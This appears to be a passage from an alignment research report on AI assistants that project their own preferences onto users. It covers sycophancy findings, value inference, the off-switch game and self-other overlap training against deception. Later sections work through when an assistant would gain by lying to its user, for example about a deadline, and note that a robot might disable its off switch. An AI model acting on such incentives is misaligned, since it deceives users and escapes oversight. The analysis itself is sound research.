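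*Rationality Check!* (2025) also found that models are more cooperative and more uniform than human groups, and *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) cites research in which models simulate the average person well but underestimate how much real opinions vary. An assistant that projects an average taste will be roughly right about many users but consistently wrong about the same minority. For example, if most people would rather finish a report than leave it overnight, an assistant that assumes this of everyone will be wrong about users who would rather go to bed.

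### Taking over the user's view

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, may be the reverse of projection. A projecting assistant tells a tired user that she surely wants to finish, while a sycophantic one might call her weak second chapter excellent because she thinks it is. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models acting as judges preferred the more flattering of two replies about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

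*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gives evidence that people's views can change a model's own choices as well as its manners. After reading about people who preferred one currency to another, models tended to copy the preference even when it contradicted the currencies' real value. They did so even when the behaviour they read about revealed nothing about people's preferences, or when the text explicitly called it a bias.

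Sycophancy can hide projection from a tester. If the prompt says that Bob wants the cookbook, a model that echoes whatever people say will send him to the room with the cookbook, even if it would otherwise have assumed he wanted the camera. The model's stated preference may also repeat something the user said earlier. Testers should therefore record the model's preference before showing it anyone else's view.

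## How an AI could share concern without sharing preferences

An assistant's concern for its user and its picture of what she wants can come from different sources. In the scoring formula introduced earlier, concern is the weight w_U, and the picture is G_U, the assistant's estimate of how good each result is for her. Designers could set the weight through merging or by some other means, and have the assistant estimate G_U from evidence about her, such as what she says and does. This helps only if the evidence is good and the assistant behaves sensibly when it has too little.

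### Imagining, noticing differences and asking

Across 25 experiments, *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) found that participants were slightly less accurate when they tried to imagine being the person they were judging than when they received no such instruction (d = −0.23). The tasks ranged from reading emotions in photographs to predicting which activities a spouse enjoys. Popular advice recommends putting yourself in other people's shoes to understand them, and about two-thirds of the people surveyed beforehand expected this to improve accuracy.

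Imagining did make people less egocentric in a study that used a story about a girl whose sister moves her violin while she is out. Participants who imagined being the girl were less likely to expect her to look in the new place, which they knew about but she didn't. In the error formula, imagining may lower w, the reliance on one's own view, but projecting less doesn't supply any information about the other person. When Eyal and colleagues instead told people to base their predictions on their own answers, projection rose but accuracy did not fall significantly.

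Only the last experiment compared imagining with asking. It involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris". Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent those five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

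| What predictors did first | Average error | Exactly right, out of 20 | Expected to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used whatever strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined being their partner | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Unsurprisingly, asking helped, although predictors still had to turn a spoken answer into a number. The more useful finding is that they barely noticed the benefit, since confidence did not differ reliably between the groups. On average, people expected to get about 14 statements right but got about 6. An assistant that misjudged its own accuracy in the same way would not know when it needed to ask.

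Asking also helped only with the statements the couple discussed. On the rest, predictors did no better than those who had asked nothing, because answers to the survey's statements were largely unrelated. An assistant that has asked a user about films may know nothing more about how she likes to spend her evenings. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a later review by two of the same researchers, recommends asking as the most widely effective way to understand someone. People can still give wrong answers. A user who doesn't want to seem lazy may say she is happy to carry on when she isn't.

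Predictors' own opinions correlated more strongly with their predictions when they had asked about everything (0.53) than when they used their own strategy (0.35). Eyal and colleagues suspect that predictors had moved their own opinions towards their partner's, rather than projecting more. A tester who measured an assistant's preferences only after it had talked to the user could mistake the same kind of shift for projection.

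A standing instruction such as "users differ from you" might take less effort than asking users what they prefer, but it would not tell an assistant how they differ, and research on people gives it only weak support. Todd, Hanko and colleagues (2011), in *When Focusing on Differences Leads to Similar Perspectives*, had people list either differences or similarities between pictures. Those who listed differences were then less likely to assume that others shared their private knowledge, and more likely to take another person's visual viewpoint. But *Changing views* (2019) repeated the visual experiment with a larger group and found no effect, and Whitt (2016) judged another replication attempt inconclusive. Ames, Mor and Toma found that thinking about differences reduced projection when people had themselves in mind but increased it when they had a group in mind.

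### Learning what someone wants from what they do

An agent that can't ask another party what it values can infer those values from the other party's behaviour and then serve them. *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (Potapov and Rodionov, 2013) simulates a simple version of this. Two agents, a helper and a partner, share a small world in which both their actions affect what happens next. Each has its own reward, and the helper never sees the partner's.

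The helper repeats one action whenever a situation comes up and counts how often the situation recurs, then does the same with another action. Because the partner steers towards situations that bring it reward, the situation should recur more often when the helper's action there rewards the partner. The helper uses the relative frequencies to estimate how much the partner values each action, then adds these estimates to its own reward when choosing what to do.

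Suppose an assistant opens the report every evening for a week, then plays music every evening for the next week. If the user turns on her laptop on two evenings in the first week and six in the second, the relative frequencies are 0.25 for the report and 0.75 for the music. The assistant's own preference for finished reports doesn't affect that estimate.

In the simulation, the partner earned least when the helper followed only its own reward. The partner earned almost as much when the helper used the estimates as when it received the partner's true reward. The helper's own earnings fell, which Potapov and Rodionov accepted because serving the partner mattered more. The partner's poor result with a selfish helper suggests that the two agents had different preferences, which was never the case in the published experiments on SOO fine-tuning.

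The method works because the partner reliably pursues its reward. But people also return to things they regret, so someone who checks her work email every midnight would seem to love it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of observation removes the need for assumptions about which actions reflect a person's wishes. How often someone does something also doesn't show how strongly they want it. Potapov and Rodionov note that the estimates would generally need rescaling before the helper adds them to its own reward, though their simulations worked without it.

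Another of their simulations bears on whether concern can outlast the reward that produced it. While an agent was learning, it received a large penalty for entering one dangerous state. The researchers then removed the penalty and changed the agent's other rewards. In one world, an ordinary learner then entered the dangerous state 30.2% of the time. An agent that had stored its earlier values and kept adding them to its rewards did so 2.1% of the time, the same as an agent that still received the penalty. Results were similar in the two other worlds.

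Storing values could keep an agent's concern for others from being unlearned, as the value of Joe's cookie was. But stored values stay fixed, so they suit a danger that stays in one place better than a user whose wishes change from evening to evening. Designers would do better to store how much weight the assistant gives the user's welfare and let it keep revising its view of what her welfare consists of.

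### Kindness scored by the model's own rewards

A proposal can aim at another person's good and still use the AI's own preferences to define that good. *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) defines kindness as a motivation to maximise another person's reward, and suggests using simulated conversations to train this motivation into language models. The model replies to a user's message, then writes the user's next message itself. A program swaps the names so that this new message seems to come from the model, and the model's own reward functions score it. Training treats that score as the user's reward.

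Using the model's reward function to score a reply it wrote for the user assumes that the user has the same reward function. Suppose the assistant tells a tired user that she is nearly there, then writes her reply as "Great, let's finish." If the assistant's reward function favours finished tasks, that reply scores well, and training strengthens the habit of urging her on, even though she hasn't replied herself.

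Hewson acknowledges that people's wants will differ greatly from the model's, whatever motivations developers give it. Hewson suggests that the model learn a person's reward from that person's situation and actions, using parts of the network that are as little involved as possible in the model's own behaviour. The model would keep its concern for the person but infer what they want from evidence instead of projecting its own preferences onto them. Hewson reports no experiments on the approach, with or without this change.

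### Why the assistant should be unsure

Evidence about a person always leaves some doubt, and that doubt is useful, as *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows. A robot wants to do what is good for a human but may not know what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. A rational human allows the action only if it is good for her, so the robot learns from her choice.

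The numbers in this example are this report's own. An assistant is considering cancelling its user's evening plans to make time for a report she has to work on. It thinks this would be worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant lets her decide, she allows the action if it is good for her and blocks it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

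| What the assistant believes | Act at once | Switch off | Let her decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.6, −20 with probability 0.4 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| +10 with probability 0.6, +4 with probability 0.4 | 7.6 | 0 | 7.6 |

An assistant that projects its own liking for finished reports, and is certain of +10, sees no gain in letting her decide. The last row shows that being unsure isn't enough. The assistant there is unsure how much she would like the change but has ruled out her disliking it, so it also sees no gain in letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot gains from deferring to a rational human if it gives some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad.

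Certainty does more damage once the assistant allows for human error. Suppose the user makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the stakes. For the assistant in the first row, letting her decide is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e,

which is better than switching off as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43%. For the assistant that is certain of +10, letting her decide is worth 10(1 − e), which is less than acting at once if she has even a small chance of being wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general point: a robot that is certain what the human wants should defer only if she is perfectly rational.

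Their example of a human who shouldn't have the final say is a toddler travelling alone in a self-driving car. A projecting assistant may treat its user the same way. If it is sure she wants to finish, it will see each refusal as a mistake and as more reason to trust her less.

An assistant's doubt about its predictions should match how often they are wrong, which developers could estimate by comparing them with users' own answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that too much uncertainty makes an agent ineffective, and users who have to approve every small edit will soon stop using the assistant. Their model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself.

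### Changing what merges

Value inference could replace merging, but developers might also change merging so that it keeps each person's wants separate. One option is to train on pairs in which the two parties want different things, such as "I want the camera and I get it" and "Bob wants the cookbook and he gets it". The present SOO loss would merge the wants as well, so a better loss would penalise only differences in how good the model takes each outcome to be for the person concerned.

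That requires confining the overlap to welfare. Suppose developers find a direction v in the model's activations that encodes how well things are going for someone. They could then replace the full loss with

welfare loss = (v·s − v·o)²,

where s and o are the self and other lists, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In a toy model with three entries, for how well things are going, which object is involved and who the person is, the self list might be (0.9, 1, 1) and the Bob list (0.3, −1, −1). The full loss is (0.36 + 4 + 4)/3, or about 2.8, and most of it comes from the object and the person. If v picks out only the first entry, the loss is 0.36. Training can remove it by valuing Bob's success at 0.9, while the cookbook stays a cookbook and Bob stays Bob.

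Real networks don't keep these things in separate entries, so developers would need a probe to find v. This may be possible, since the study of how a model encodes different characters' preferences found that a probe for what the Assistant favours partly worked for other characters too. But a model could represent Bob's success as good and still do nothing to bring it about, so developers would also have to check its choices.

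A further option is to protect the self-other distinction explicitly:

total loss = overlap loss + λ × (errors about who wants, knows and receives what),

where λ sets how much those errors count. Unlike Carauleanu and colleagues' performance term, which also preserved the agent's deception, this one would preserve only what the model needs in order to tell people apart. Their experiments include neither this term nor the other two changes, which in the form given here are the report's own suggestions.

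Research on people suggests that such a term need not weaken concern. *Self-Other Distinction Enhanced Empathic Responses in Individuals with Alexithymia* is a study of people who have trouble identifying their own emotions. The researchers laid a picture of a painful hand over each participant's hand and told half of them to see it as someone else's. As the title indicates, the distinction strengthened their empathy. This result agrees with the training experiments by de Guzman's group, though none of this work involved artificial systems.

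### The knowledge that deception needs

The strongest objection to all these designs is that an agent also needs to represent how others differ from it in order to deceive them. To send Bob to the wrong room, a model has to represent that he wants the camera, doesn't know where it is and will believe what the model tells him. If merging the model's representations of itself and Bob reduces deception by blurring these facts, separating them again may bring the deception back. Raileanu and colleagues' agents used the same ability to infer goals both to help a partner in the coin game and to beat an opponent in the recipe game.

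Defenders of a clear distinction between self and other can reply that deception needs a motive as well as a model of the other person. Suppose a lie would benefit the assistant by 5 units and harm the user by 8. An assistant that ignores her welfare scores the lie at +5 and tells it. An assistant that understands her equally well but gives her welfare the same weight as its own scores the lie at 5 − 8 = −3 and doesn't tell it.

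The SOO results offer some support for this reply, since Mistral and Gemma deceived Bob much less often and could still track his beliefs, at least on the easy Perspectives test. A useful assistant needs to track other people's beliefs anyway, because it has to notice what its user doesn't know.

Concern for a user's welfare won't keep an AI from deceiving her if the weight on her welfare is too small or if training erodes it, because the AI can still deceive her. Concern can also be a reason to lie. An assistant that is sure a user would be happier with her report finished could tell her that the deadline is tomorrow when it is actually Monday, and the more it cared about her, the stronger its motive to lie would be.

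Uncertainty removes part of that motive. In the off-switch example, the assistant that is unsure what its user wants gets an expected value of 6 from asking honestly, because her answer separates the good case from the bad one. If it lies to make sure she agrees, her answer carries no information, and the expected value falls to −2. The assistant that is certain of +10 loses nothing by lying. If it also thinks there is a 10% chance that she will refuse by mistake, it expects 9 from an honest question and 10 from a successful lie.

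With these numbers, the assistant has a reason to be honest with its user if it knows she may differ from it, but a reason to lie if it assumes she wants what it wants. The reason for honesty depends on the assistant caring about her and needing her answer, so it would disappear if the assistant could lie to her and still learn what she wants. Developers would still have to test for deception directly, especially when the assistant is confident that it knows best.
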